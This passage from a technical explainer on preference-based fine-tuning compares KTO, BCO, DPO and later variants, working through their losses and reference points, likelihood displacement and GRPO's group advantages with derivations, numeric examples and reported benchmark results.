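| Before KTO | 39.0 | 46.3 | 6.4 |
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 |
| z₀ fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 12.1 |
| Log-sigmoid in place of σ | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 |
| Straight line in place of σ | 42.0 | 6.1 | 10.3 |
| No reference model, w_good = 1.75 | 47.5 | 51.6 | 9.7 |

Removing the reference point lowered the score by about four points on each of the first two tests and barely changed it on the third, so the crude estimate of that point seems to help a little. The shape of the curve mattered much more. With a straight line, the score on BIG-Bench Hard fell to 6.1, because the push on a reply never fades, the same flaw that makes negative training collapse. The log-sigmoid version, which is cross-entropy measured from z₀, did worse than standard KTO on all three tests and worse than the starting model on one.

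Halving the weight w_good, which comes close to Kahneman and Tversky's loss aversion, also reduced the score on BIG-Bench Hard from 52.6 to 30.5, and doubling it reduced the score to 45.3. Training on only one reply from each pair, which halved the data, lowered the scores on the first two tests by only about three points, so KTO doesn't depend on seeing both replies to a prompt.

### BCO: a bound on the DPO loss

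Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, start from an ordinary classifier. It should output 1 for good replies and 0 for bad ones, and the implied reward serves as its logit, the number that σ turns into a probability. If a good reply has an implied reward of a and a bad one has b, the cross-entropy loss on the two is

−log σ(a) − log σ(−b)

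Each term needs only one reply and its label. Yet the sum is always larger than the DPO loss on the same two replies, −log σ(a − b). The proof takes two lines:

(1 + e^(−a)) × (1 + e^b) = 1 + e^(−a) + e^b + e^(b − a) > 1 + e^(−(a − b))

−log σ(a) − log σ(−b) > −log σ(a − b)

The first line comes from multiplying out the brackets and dropping two positive terms. The second comes from taking logarithms and using −log σ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)). A training run that brings the cross-entropy close to zero must therefore bring the DPO loss close to zero too, even though it never compares two replies. The bound is less informative when the cross-entropy is still large, because the DPO loss could be anywhere below it.

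The two terms dropped in the proof, e^(−a) and e^b, determine how loose the bound is. Subtracting the same number δ from both rewards leaves the DPO loss unchanged but turns these terms into e^(−(a − δ)) and e^(b − δ). Their product stays the same whatever δ is, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at the midpoint:

δ = (a + b) / 2

BCO's reward shift, δ, is halfway between the average implied reward of the good replies and that of the bad ones. BCO uses the same δ for all replies because replies with real binary labels don't come in pairs whose midpoints it could use. It keeps a moving average of δ to make training more stable.

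### The losses on the running example

In the first section's example, two training runs reached the same margin of 0.6, but the good reply became less likely in one and more likely in the other. The table uses z₀ = 0 and a δ calculated from the two replies alone.

| | Start | Good reply less likely | Good reply more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied rewards (good, bad) | 0, 0 | −0.2, −0.8 | 0.2, −0.4 |
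| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.437 | 0.437 |
| KTO, good term | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| KTO, bad term | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Cross-entropy | 1.386 | 1.169 | 1.111 |
| Cross-entropy with shift | 1.386 | 1.109 | 1.109 |

KTO's good term worsens from 0.50 to 0.55 in the run where the good reply loses probability, so a developer who logs the two terms separately will notice. The total still improves, from 1.00 to 0.86, because the bad reply has fallen further. Plain cross-entropy also distinguishes the two runs, but adding the shift removes the difference, because every reward is 0.4 higher in one run than in the other and δ moves by the same 0.4. The shift tightens the bound by making the loss value as insensitive to a uniform drift as DPO's.

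If δ stays constant during a training step, the shifted loss still pushes the good reply's probability up and the bad reply's down, each with a strength of 0.43 before multiplying by β. The good reply can lose probability anyway, because the same network weights produce both replies and pushing the bad one down may also lower the good one. In practice, BCO uses one δ for all replies, so it cancels only a drift that they share. If one good reply's probability falls while the others stay the same, its loss increases.

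Jung and colleagues criticise KTO's clamp because it stops the reference point from following the rewards below zero. For replies drawn from the reference model, the average implied reward is −β × KL(π_ref ‖ π), which falls as the policy moves away from the reference model. KTO pushes good replies above a reference point that can't go below zero, and bad replies below it. They argue that this keeps the average reward too high and the policy too close to the reference model. The argument is weaker for replies that people or other models wrote, since their average reward needn't fall. The clamp also has an advantage, as the example shows, because a reference point fixed at zero lets the loss reflect a general fall in the rewards of good replies.

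BCO's moving reference point has its own weakness when one label is much more common than the other. The formula weights the two classes equally, but according to Ma and colleagues, standard BCO averages all the rewards in a batch together. Suppose good replies average 1, bad ones average −1, and there are ten bad replies for each good one. The midpoint is 0, but the joint average is −0.82. With the joint average as the reference point, a typical bad reply gets more than three times the weight in the gradient of a typical good one. Ma and colleagues instead keep a separate moving average for each class and use the midpoint of the two. In their personalisation experiments, where the bad examples came from other users, the joint average made results worse when the classes were unequal in size. With 1.5 times as many bad examples as good ones and little data from the target user, BCO with the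 joint average did worse than fine-tuning on the good examples alone.

### Does the log-sigmoid help or hurt?

BCO's curve is the log-sigmoid, which did badly in the KTO experiments. Yet Jung and colleagues report that BCO did better than KTO and about as well as DPO on paired data. The choice of data doesn't explain the difference, since both teams used UltraFeedback. The kind of test doesn't explain it either, because the log-sigmoid also lost when the KTO team compared win rates, the measure Jung and colleagues used.

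The reference point, z₀, is a more likely explanation. The KTO paper combined the log-sigmoid with a z₀ that can't go below zero. If training has lowered the implied rewards of a good and a bad reply to −3 and −5, for example, both are below z₀.

| Loss | Push on the good reply | Push on the bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| KTO, z₀ = 0 | 0.045 | 0.007 |
| Log-sigmoid, reference point 0 | 0.953 | 0.007 |
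| Log-sigmoid, reference point −4 | 0.269 | 0.269 |

With the reference point fixed at 0, the log-sigmoid puts a large weight on the good reply and almost none on the bad one, so training becomes little more than fine-tuning on good replies. The shift restores the balance between the two. Jung and colleagues' results fit this account. Cross-entropy without the shift beat the fine-tuned starting model in every case but did worse than DPO, and adding the shift clearly improved it. Both teams therefore got weaker results from a log-sigmoid without a moving reference point.

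Tuning may also have affected the results. Unless they stated otherwise, Ethayarajh and colleagues used DPO's default learning rate for every method, and it may not suit all of them equally well.

The two losses also differ when judges disagree. If 60% of judges label a reply good, the average KTO loss with equal weights is 0.6 × (1 − σ(s)) + 0.4 × σ(s), or 0.6 − 0.2 × σ(s), which keeps falling as s increases. KTO therefore keeps raising the reward, as it would if every judge had labeled the reply good, though the gradient shrinks toward zero. Cross-entropy is lowest at σ(s) = 0.6, where s is about 0.4, so the reward settles at a value that reflects the split. Following the majority is useful when the other 40% of labels are mistakes, but cross-entropy preserves more of the information in the labels when people really do disagree.

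Ethayarajh and colleagues make a similar point about contradictory comparisons, proving that a KTO step with equal weights always makes the majority's choice relatively more likely, whereas the best policy under DPO may still favour the minority's choice. This is less damaging to DPO than it sounds. With a 60–40 split and β at 0.1, DPO's best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the majority's choice over the minority's by about 58, so the minority's choice stays ahead only if the reference model favoured it by more than that.

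### When praise and criticism come from different prompts

The bound on the DPO loss compares two replies to the same prompt. With unpaired labels, it holds only if the good and bad replies come from the same mix of prompts. This condition fails if, for example, users praise a chatbot mostly for poems and criticise it mostly for code.

The first version of Jung and colleagues' paper corrects the mismatch by giving each bad reply a weight:

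weight = share of the prompt among praised replies / share of the prompt among criticised replies

Suppose poems make up 80% of the good replies and 20% of the bad ones, and the rest are code. Bad poems then get a weight of 4 and bad code a weight of 0.25. After weighting, the bad replies are 80% poems and 20% code, like the good ones. Real prompts rarely repeat, so the method trains a small classifier to predict from a prompt's embedding whether its reply was labelled good. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of good and bad examples, the weight is the predicted probability of a good label divided by that of a bad one.

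Jung and colleagues tested this on replies GPT-3.5 had written for UltraFeedback, where the share of top scores varied greatly between tasks. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model and compared its answers with GPT-3.5's.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.2% |
| With the shift | 13.8% |
| With the reweighting | 14.8% |
| With both | 16.2% |

Jung and colleagues don't consider the gain from either change alone significant. The result also depended on classifier quality. With a single classifier instead of a group of eight, the full method won only 14.6% of the time. In another experiment, they made the mix of prompts uneven. On one of the two tasks, KTO and the version without reweighting could do worse than the fine-tuned model they started from, while the reweighted version always did better than that model.

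In the example, reweighting reduces the influence of bad code to a quarter, although code is where the chatbot most needs to improve. It also can't supply the missing examples of good code. In Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer*, reweighting is optional and recommended when the two sets of prompts differ a lot. The trainer also limits the weights to between 0.5 and 10 by default, which would raise the weight on bad code to 0.5. Code would then make up a third of the weighted bad replies, compared with a fifth of the good ones.

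### Zero is not the threshold for a good reply

KTO with z₀ at 0 and BCO without the shift push good replies above an implied reward of zero and bad replies below it. It is tempting to conclude that, after training, any reply with a positive implied reward is acceptable. But for the policy that exactly maximises the RLHF objective, the implied reward and the true reward r are related by

implied reward = r(x, y) − β log Z(x)

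Z(x) is the average of e^(r(x, y)/β) over the reference model's replies to the prompt. An implied reward of zero means the true reward equals β log Z(x), which varies by prompt.

Prompts A and B from the section on scorers illustrate this effect. Both replies to A were acceptable, and neither reply to B was. Suppose these are the only possible replies to each prompt, the reference model gives each reply a probability of 0.5, and β is 0.1.

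| Reply | True reward | β log Z(x) | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, first reply | 2 | 1.93 | 0.07 |
| Prompt A, second reply | 1 | 1.93 | −0.93 |
| Prompt B, first reply | −1 | −1.07 | 0.07 |
| Prompt B, second reply | −2 | −1.07 | −0.93 |

The implied rewards are the same for both prompts. A cut-off at zero would reject an acceptable reply to prompt A and accept an unacceptable reply to prompt B.

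The underlying reason is that a model's probabilities add up to 1, so a policy can't make every reply to an easy prompt more likely, or every reply to a hard prompt less likely. Real prompts have far more than two possible replies, so training can raise several good ones at once by taking probability from replies that nobody labelled. But a reply that was already common has little room to rise. If the reference model answers "Canberra." with probability 0.9, that answer's implied reward can't exceed 0.011, however many judges approve of it, and a rare, mediocre reply could easily score higher.

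The reference points in KTO and BCO don't solve this problem. BCO's δ is a single number for all prompts. KTO's z₀ differs by prompt in theory, but in practice the whole batch shares one estimate. Even the exact value measures how far the policy has moved, not how good its replies are. To accept or reject replies by their implied rewards, a developer has to choose a cut-off using separate labelled replies, and one cut-off may not suit every kind of prompt.

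## Training on pairs: reward models and DPO

A pairwise loss doesn't need the estimated reference points that KTO and BCO use, because every preferred reply comes with a rejected one. Developers can use the pairs to train a separate reward model and then adjust the policy to get high rewards, or train the policy directly on the pairs with DPO. Both methods in theory produce the same policy, but DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred replies.

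### The reward-model route

In the standard method, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, developers sample two replies to each prompt from a fine-tuned model, and people pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The reward model is often a copy of the fine-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Since the pairs determine only the differences between scores, developers usually shift the scores so that they average zero.

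The policy then writes new replies, and each one earns

score = r(x, y) − β × [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

The second part, averaged over the policy's replies, is β times the KL divergence, so this is the RLHF objective from the first section. Developers can't pass a gradient from the score back through the written reply because text consists of discrete tokens. They therefore use reinforcement learning, usually Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update moves the policy.

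Training a policy against a reward model is slow, because the policy has to keep writing replies during training and several large models have to run together. But if training makes a new kind of bad reply more likely, the policy soon starts writing such replies, and a low score from the reward model pushes their probability back down. This safeguard depends on the reward model scoring those replies correctly.

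### Deriving DPO

DPO comes from solving the RLHF objective on paper. For one prompt, the best policy maximises the average score of its replies. Dividing the score by −β turns this into minimising the average of

log [π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β))]

The denominator is the reference model's probability of a reply, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. These products don't add up to 1, but dividing each by their sum gives a proper probability distribution q:

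Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

q(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ q) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is q.

The table works this out for the question about Australia's capital, with three possible replies, invented rewards and β = 1.

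| Reply | Reference probability | Reward | Product | Best policy | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra. | 0.20 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.56 | 1.04 |
| I'm not sure. | 0.20 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Sydney. | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.23 | −0.96 |

The products add up to 2.62, which is Z(x). Each implied reward is lower than the true reward by log 2.62, or 0.96.

For a real model, the sum in Z(x) runs over every possible reply, and nobody can compute it. Rafailov and colleagues avoid the problem by solving the formula for the reward:

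r(x, y) = β × log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between the rewards of two replies. Both replies answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), which cancels when we subtract them. In the table, "Canberra." scores 2 higher than "Sydney." in both the true and the implied rewards. This difference is the margin, and putting it into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss, −log σ(margin).

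Rafailov and colleagues also prove that DPO can represent any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt. With exact optimisation, DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model would therefore reach the same policy. But in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert points out that DPO optimises towards a solution fixed by the dataset and β, while reinforcement learning computes each update from newly generated replies.

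### The gradient and its weight

One step of DPO moves the model's parameters in the direction

β × σ(−margin) × [∇ log π(good reply) − ∇ log π(bad reply)]

Here ∇ is the gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises a quantity fastest. The term in brackets pushes the good reply's probability up and the bad one's down with equal strength, and the factor σ(−margin) sets that strength for each pair.

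| Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weight could make the model degenerate. This is probably because the push to lower a bad reply's probability never weakens, which is also why negative training collapses.

A pair's weight fades slowly. With β at 0.1, the gap between the two log-probabilities has to grow by 50 to produce a margin of 5. In the GPT-2 run from the first section, the average gap grew by 42 between the first pass through the data and the hundredth. At that β, this growth alone would cut a pair's weight from 0.5 to about 0.014. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* notes that easy pairs then stop contributing to training, so the remaining updates come from the hard ones.

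### How a good reply loses probability

In the running example, DPO reduces the loss from 0.693 to 0.437, but the good reply's log-probability falls from −40 to −42, which makes the reply 0.135 times as likely as before. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement, meaning that the average log-probability of the preferred replies falls while the preference loss improves.

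This seems odd, because every DPO step includes an upward push on the good reply. But the same parameters produce both replies, so the downward push on the bad reply affects the good one too. Let G be the squared length of the good reply's gradient, B the squared length of the bad reply's, and O the dot product of the two, which measures their overlap. Leaving out a common factor for the size of the step, a small step changes the log-probabilities by roughly

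good reply: G − O

bad reply: O − B

gap between them: G + B − 2O

The change in the gap equals the squared length of the difference between the two gradients, so it can't be negative. But the good reply loses probability whenever the overlap, O, is larger than G. If G is 10, B is 20 and O is 12, the changes are −2 for the good reply, −8 for the bad reply and +6 for the gap, as in the running example.

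Displacement can also be seen as a correct solution, because DPO's loss can be derived from more than the RLHF objective. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove that the same loss follows from an objective whose KL penalty covers only the replies in the dataset. For a labelled reply whose probability is t times the reference model's, that penalty is proportional to t log t, which is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. The best policy under this objective makes every labelled reply at most 0.37 times as likely as it is under the reference model, as long as some unlabelled reply has a reward at least as high. Such a reply nearly always exists when only two replies per prompt are labelled.

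### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Researchers had previously attributed displacement to small models, long replies, large datasets or the fine-tuning that precedes DPO. Razin and colleagues showed that it can occur without any of them. In each run, they used DPO to train a model on one prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and a pair of one-token replies. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

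| Model | Preferred, rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes, No | 0.96 → 0.27 | None listed |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.77 | None listed |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None listed |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

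When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the lost probability went to variants of the preferred answer, such as "yes" in lower case. When they had similar meanings, much of it went to answers that meant the opposite. Models that skipped the initial fine-tuning behaved similarly.

This happens because of how a model computes logits. Each token has a vector, and the token's logit is the dot product of this vector with the model's internal summary of the text so far. A DPO step moves that summary in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose the vectors had just one dimension, for agreement, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. If "No" is preferred and "Never" is rejected, the difference is +1, so the step moves the summary towards agreement. The logit of "Yes" then rises by 1, while "No" falls by 1 and "Never" by 2. The step makes "No" more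 likely relative to "Never", but it also makes the model output "Yes" more often. Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, and training changes them too, but Razin and colleagues prove that the same subtraction determines which tokens gain most.

For longer replies, they derive a similarity score from the model's internal vectors, called hidden embeddings. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) adds up the vectors at each position of a reply and computes

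CHES = (sum for good reply) · (sum for bad reply) − (sum for good reply) · (sum for good reply)

This has the same form as O − G above, so a high score predicts that the good reply will lose probability. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Preferred replies lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other didn't predict the losses, so two replies with very different wording can still have a high CHES score.

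### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could undo safety training. They took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, and had each model write two replies to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests. An AI judge marked each reply as a refusal or not. If only one reply was a refusal, it became the preferred one. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them. DPO on these pairs should have made the models refuse more often.

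| Model | Refusals before DPO | Refusals after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the rates on new prompts fell by similar amounts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both replies were refusals, so DPO mostly taught the models to prefer one refusal to another. As with "No" and "Never", the preferred refusal lost probability, and some of it went to replies that complied. Training only on pairs with two refusals, or only on pairs with none, also reduced refusals.

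The training aimed only to make the model refuse, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the result. A binary label would have marked both refusals as good, and a likelihood-based loss would have made both more likely.

### When the fall is harmless

Displacement does no damage if the replies that gain probability are as good as the preferred one. Razin and colleagues think this is often the case in general instruction training, where DPO has improved many models despite the falling probabilities. But the log-probabilities of the labelled replies don't show which other replies gained probability. A judge can easily check this for refusals, but an open-ended request has too many possible replies to sort.

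Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, give another reason why quality can improve. After training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, they measured how much the log-probability of each token had changed. For most tokens, it had changed by less than 2.5 in either direction, but the token that fell most in a reply had typically dropped by about 10, making it some 22,000 times less likely. The log-probability of a preferred reply can therefore fall by 2 overall because one token lost 10 while the others together gained 8. The model will choose another word at that position, but it may still write something very similar to the rest of the reply.

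A fall in probability spread over a few tokens is harmless only if those tokens don't matter. In a refusal that begins "I can't help", losing "can't" would change the rest of the reply.

### Putting likelihood back into the loss

The simplest remedy adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the good reply, with a weight λ:

loss = −log σ(margin) − λ × log π(good reply)

*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead multiplies the bad reply's implied reward by a factor f between 0 and 1, which weakens the downward push. The table applies both methods to the earlier example with G = 10, B = 20 and O = 12. The likelihood term adds an upward push on the good reply that is 0.3 times as strong as DPO's.

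| Method | Change in good reply | Change in bad reply | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −2 | −8 | +6 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | +1 | −4.4 | +5.4 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.75 | +1 | −3 | +4 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.5 | +4 | +2 | +2 |

Both methods make the good reply more likely than it would otherwise be, but leave a smaller gap between the good and bad replies. At f = 0.5, even the bad reply becomes more likely. Yang and colleagues prove that the gain for the good reply and the loss in the gap are both proportional to 1 − f, at least for a single training step. They checked the direction of both effects on UltraFeedback with a fine-tuned Llama 3-8B, and found that reducing f would help the good reply in 71.4% of pairs and slow the growth of the gap in 81.7%. They recommend keeping f close to 1, and report that models trained this way can outscore DPO-trained models on MT-Bench, a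 set of conversations that an AI judge scores.

DPO-Shift looks like a small change to a pairwise loss, but simple algebra splits its margin into two parts:

good − f × bad = f × (good − bad) + (1 − f) × good

Here "good" and "bad" stand for the implied rewards. The last part depends only on the good reply, so it is a likelihood-based term. DPO's loss is 0.437 for both training runs compared in the first section. With f at 0.75, the loss is 0.513 for the run in which the good reply lost probability and 0.474 for the run in which it gained probability.

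Some pairs in UltraFeedback contain two replies that barely differ. Yang and colleagues found one in which both the chosen and the rejected reply are "Female." DPO's upward push on the chosen reply and downward push on the rejected one cancel exactly, so the model learns nothing from this pair. DPO-Shift at f = 0.75 keeps a quarter of the upward push, so it fine-tunes the model on the answer whether or not it is right.

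*SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) drops the reference model and combines three terms. The first raises the likelihood of the good reply. The second penalises the model when tokens in the bad reply become too unlikely, since most of those tokens are usually harmless. The third widens the gap between the two replies' average log-probability per token, but falls to exactly zero once that gap reaches 1.5. SimPO is another pairwise loss without a reference model. The table shows MT-Bench scores out of 10 after training on UltraFeedback.

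| Model | Fine-tuned only | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 4.56 | 4.92 | 4.22 | 5.49 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.40 | 5.30 | 5.72 | 5.93 |
| Gemma3-4B | 4.71 | 5.15 | 5.03 | 6.15 |

On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder prompts, SLIME beat DPO with two of the three models, though the margins were small compared with the uncertainty. Removing the likelihood term lowered Gemma's MT-Bench score the most, from 6.15 to 5.21. Removing any one of the other parts lowered it to between 5.74 and 5.90. The term for the good reply's likelihood therefore seems to account for most of the benefit.

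SLIME has seven extra settings to tune, and Afanasyev and Iov tested only small models on one dataset. Its floor on the probability of the bad reply's tokens could also hinder safety training, where a developer may want some words to become very rare.

Im and colleagues use a gentler constraint, penalising any change in the combined probability of the two labelled replies, after adjusting for length. In their example, the reference model gives replies A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the only training pair prefers B to A. The table shows two ways training might end.

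| | A (rejected) | B (preferred) | C (unlabelled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| After displacement | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| With the total for A and B preserved | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

In both cases B ends up 2.5 times as likely as A, so DPO's loss is the same. The penalty rules out the outcome in the middle row. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the penalty produced relative improvements of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and more than 9% on general benchmarks. However, it also keeps probability on the pair when C is better than either labelled reply.

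All of these remedies make the loss depend on how likely each reply is, whereas pairwise losses by definition depend only on the difference between the two. Most of them also treat the preferred reply as good in itself, but a preferred reply can still be dangerous, like the advice about mixing bleach and ammonia. A developer who adds a likelihood term should therefore check that the preferred replies are acceptable, which means collecting something close to a binary label.

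Pipano and colleagues' SquaredPO keeps the loss closer to DPO. It divides β by the ratio of a reply's current probability to its original one. Once the good reply in the running example has fallen to 0.135 times its original probability, its β has risen from 0.1 to 0.74, so a further fall increases the loss much more. The same rule applies to the bad reply, where it ends training early. By the time a bad reply's log-probability has fallen by 3, its implied reward is about −6, compared with −0.3 under DPO. If the good reply hasn't moved, the pair's weight is then almost zero. In a test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

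### Limiting how far the policy moves

*Proximal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies to preference pairs PPO's idea of limiting each update to keep training stable. The method saves a snapshot of the policy, takes three steps on the same small batch, then saves a new snapshot. It multiplies each reply's implied reward by the ratio of its current probability to its probability under the snapshot, and clips this ratio to between 0.85 and 1.15. A penalty on the KL divergence from the reference model limits how far the policy moves overall. The paper also applies this clipping to KTO's rewards.

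For GPT-2 on HH-RLHF, the average KL divergence per token was 1.13 with DPO, 0.87 with clipped DPO and 0.41 with clipped KTO. Accuracy at ranking new pairs was 56.0%, 54.7% and 59.3%, respectively. Each test used only 100 pairs, so these differences could be due to chance. The training sets had 400 pairs and the largest model had a billion parameters, so it is hard to say how the method would behave at normal scale.

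Limiting movement slows displacement but doesn't address its cause, so the good reply can still lose probability. The clip also doesn't strictly limit movement, because it caps only the ratio that multiplies the implied reward. The implied reward itself still has a gradient, so training can keep pushing a reply beyond the range. When Liu and colleagues took five steps per snapshot instead of three, the KL divergence rose above 60 and accuracy collapsed.

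### Removing pairs that are too similar

A developer can remove the pairs that cause displacement instead of changing the loss. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Without the adjustment, a long rejected reply would get a high score for its length alone, because hidden embeddings nearly always point in broadly similar directions.

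Training on the remaining pairs no longer reduced refusals. Keeping all the pairs and adding a likelihood term to the loss also prevented the drop, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but keeping more brought the problem back. Training on a different dataset, with replies from many models and human labels, caused no displacement even without filtering.

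Filtering takes little compute, since it needs only a single pass through the data, but it wastes most of the judges' work. Comparisons are most useful for pairs of two similar good replies, and these pairs tend to have high CHES scores, so filtering tends to remove them. A developer who wants to teach fine distinctions between good replies may have to keep these pairs and accept one of the changes to the loss.

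### When judges contradict each other

Two people may look at the same pair and choose different replies. Suppose a share p of judges prefers reply a to reply b, and the rest prefer b. The average DPO loss is then

−p × log σ(margin) − (1 − p) × log σ(−margin)

It is lowest when σ(margin) = p, so the margin settles at log(p/(1 − p)). Written in terms of the policy, this means

π(a)/π(b) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/β) × π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)

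Training multiplies the reference model's odds of a over b by a factor that depends only on the votes and β. If the reference model favoured b by more than this factor, b remains the more likely reply even though most judges preferred a. Ethayarajh and colleagues use this condition in their theorem that DPO's best policy can favour the minority's choice.

| Majority | Factor with β = 0.1 | Factor with β = 0.5 |
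|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.5 | 1.08 |
| 55% | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 58 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 3.5 billion | 81 |

In the running example, the reference model was 7.4 times as likely to write the bad reply as the good one. With β at 0.1, a 55% majority for the good reply would only make the two equally likely. Larger gaps are common between replies of different lengths. If the majority's choice started at a log-probability of −60 and the minority's at −40, it would take a majority of about 88% to make the majority's choice more likely.

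However, a particular long reply is nearly always less likely than a particular short one, and the model may express the majority's view in many other wordings. Fitting a reward model to the same votes and then optimising exactly with the same β would give the same policy as DPO, because the KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the reference model.

The proof of the theorem's other half, that a KTO step favours the majority's choice, assumes that the prompt has only two possible replies, that good and bad labels have equal weights, and that the reference point stays fixed during the step. It establishes the direction of the step but not where training ends.

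Most datasets have only one vote per pair, which to DPO looks like unanimous agreement. With p = 1, the best margin is infinite, so the loss keeps rewarding a wider gap and the KL penalty loses its force. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), one of the variants in Lambert's lecture, replaces the logistic loss with a squared one that has a finite target:

loss = [change in the gap − 1/(2β)]²

With β at 0.1, IPO's target is for the gap to grow by 5. The gap in the running example grew by 6, so IPO would narrow it slightly. But the loss still depends only on the gap, and Razin and colleagues also found displacement with IPO.

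Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that DPO should do better on preferences with little noise and few contradictions, and KTO on messier data. Their contradictions include cycles, in which most judges prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. But their theorem covers only two replies, and KTO has no advantage in a symmetrical cycle. If each of these majorities is two-thirds, every reply wins half of its comparisons. Splitting the pairs into individually labelled replies for KTO then gives each reply as many good labels as bad ones. KTO's updates cancel, as do DPO's, so neither method changes the policy from where it started.

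## Labelling the model's own new replies during training

DPO, KTO and BCO usually learn from stored replies that people or AI judges labelled before training began. A developer can also have the current model write new replies throughout training, with each reply labelled immediately. This suits tasks where a program can do the labelling, for example by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. Researchers call training on such labels reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The labels are binary, but the best-known RLVR method uses them to compare replies to the same prompt. Penalising a model's mistakes is also much safer when the replies are new.

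### How GRPO turns labels into comparisons

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several replies to each prompt. A checker gives each correct reply a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0. GRPO then computes an advantage for each reply, using a formula that *Range-GRPO* (2026) sets out:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

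Training raises the probability of replies with a positive advantage and lowers that of replies with a negative one. The further the advantage is from zero, the stronger the effect.

Suppose two of eight replies are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct reply has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58.

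| Correct replies out of eight | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training strongly raises the probability of a rare successful reply to a hard prompt and strongly lowers that of a rare failed reply to an easy prompt. *Beyond Variance* (2026) uses this effect to train a model on as few as two prompts, one hard and one easy.

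Adding the same amount to every reward in a group leaves the advantages unchanged, which is the property that defines a pairwise loss. The link is closer still in Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If a share p of the replies is correct, each correct reply has a weight of 1 − p and each wrong one −p, as *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives. Averaged over the group, the update is

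p × (1 − p) × [average gradient of correct replies − average gradient of wrong replies]

This update has the same form as a DPO step. With two correct replies and six wrong ones, it is equivalent to pairing each correct reply with each wrong one and weighting all 12 pairs equally. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts, but not how its replies are compared.

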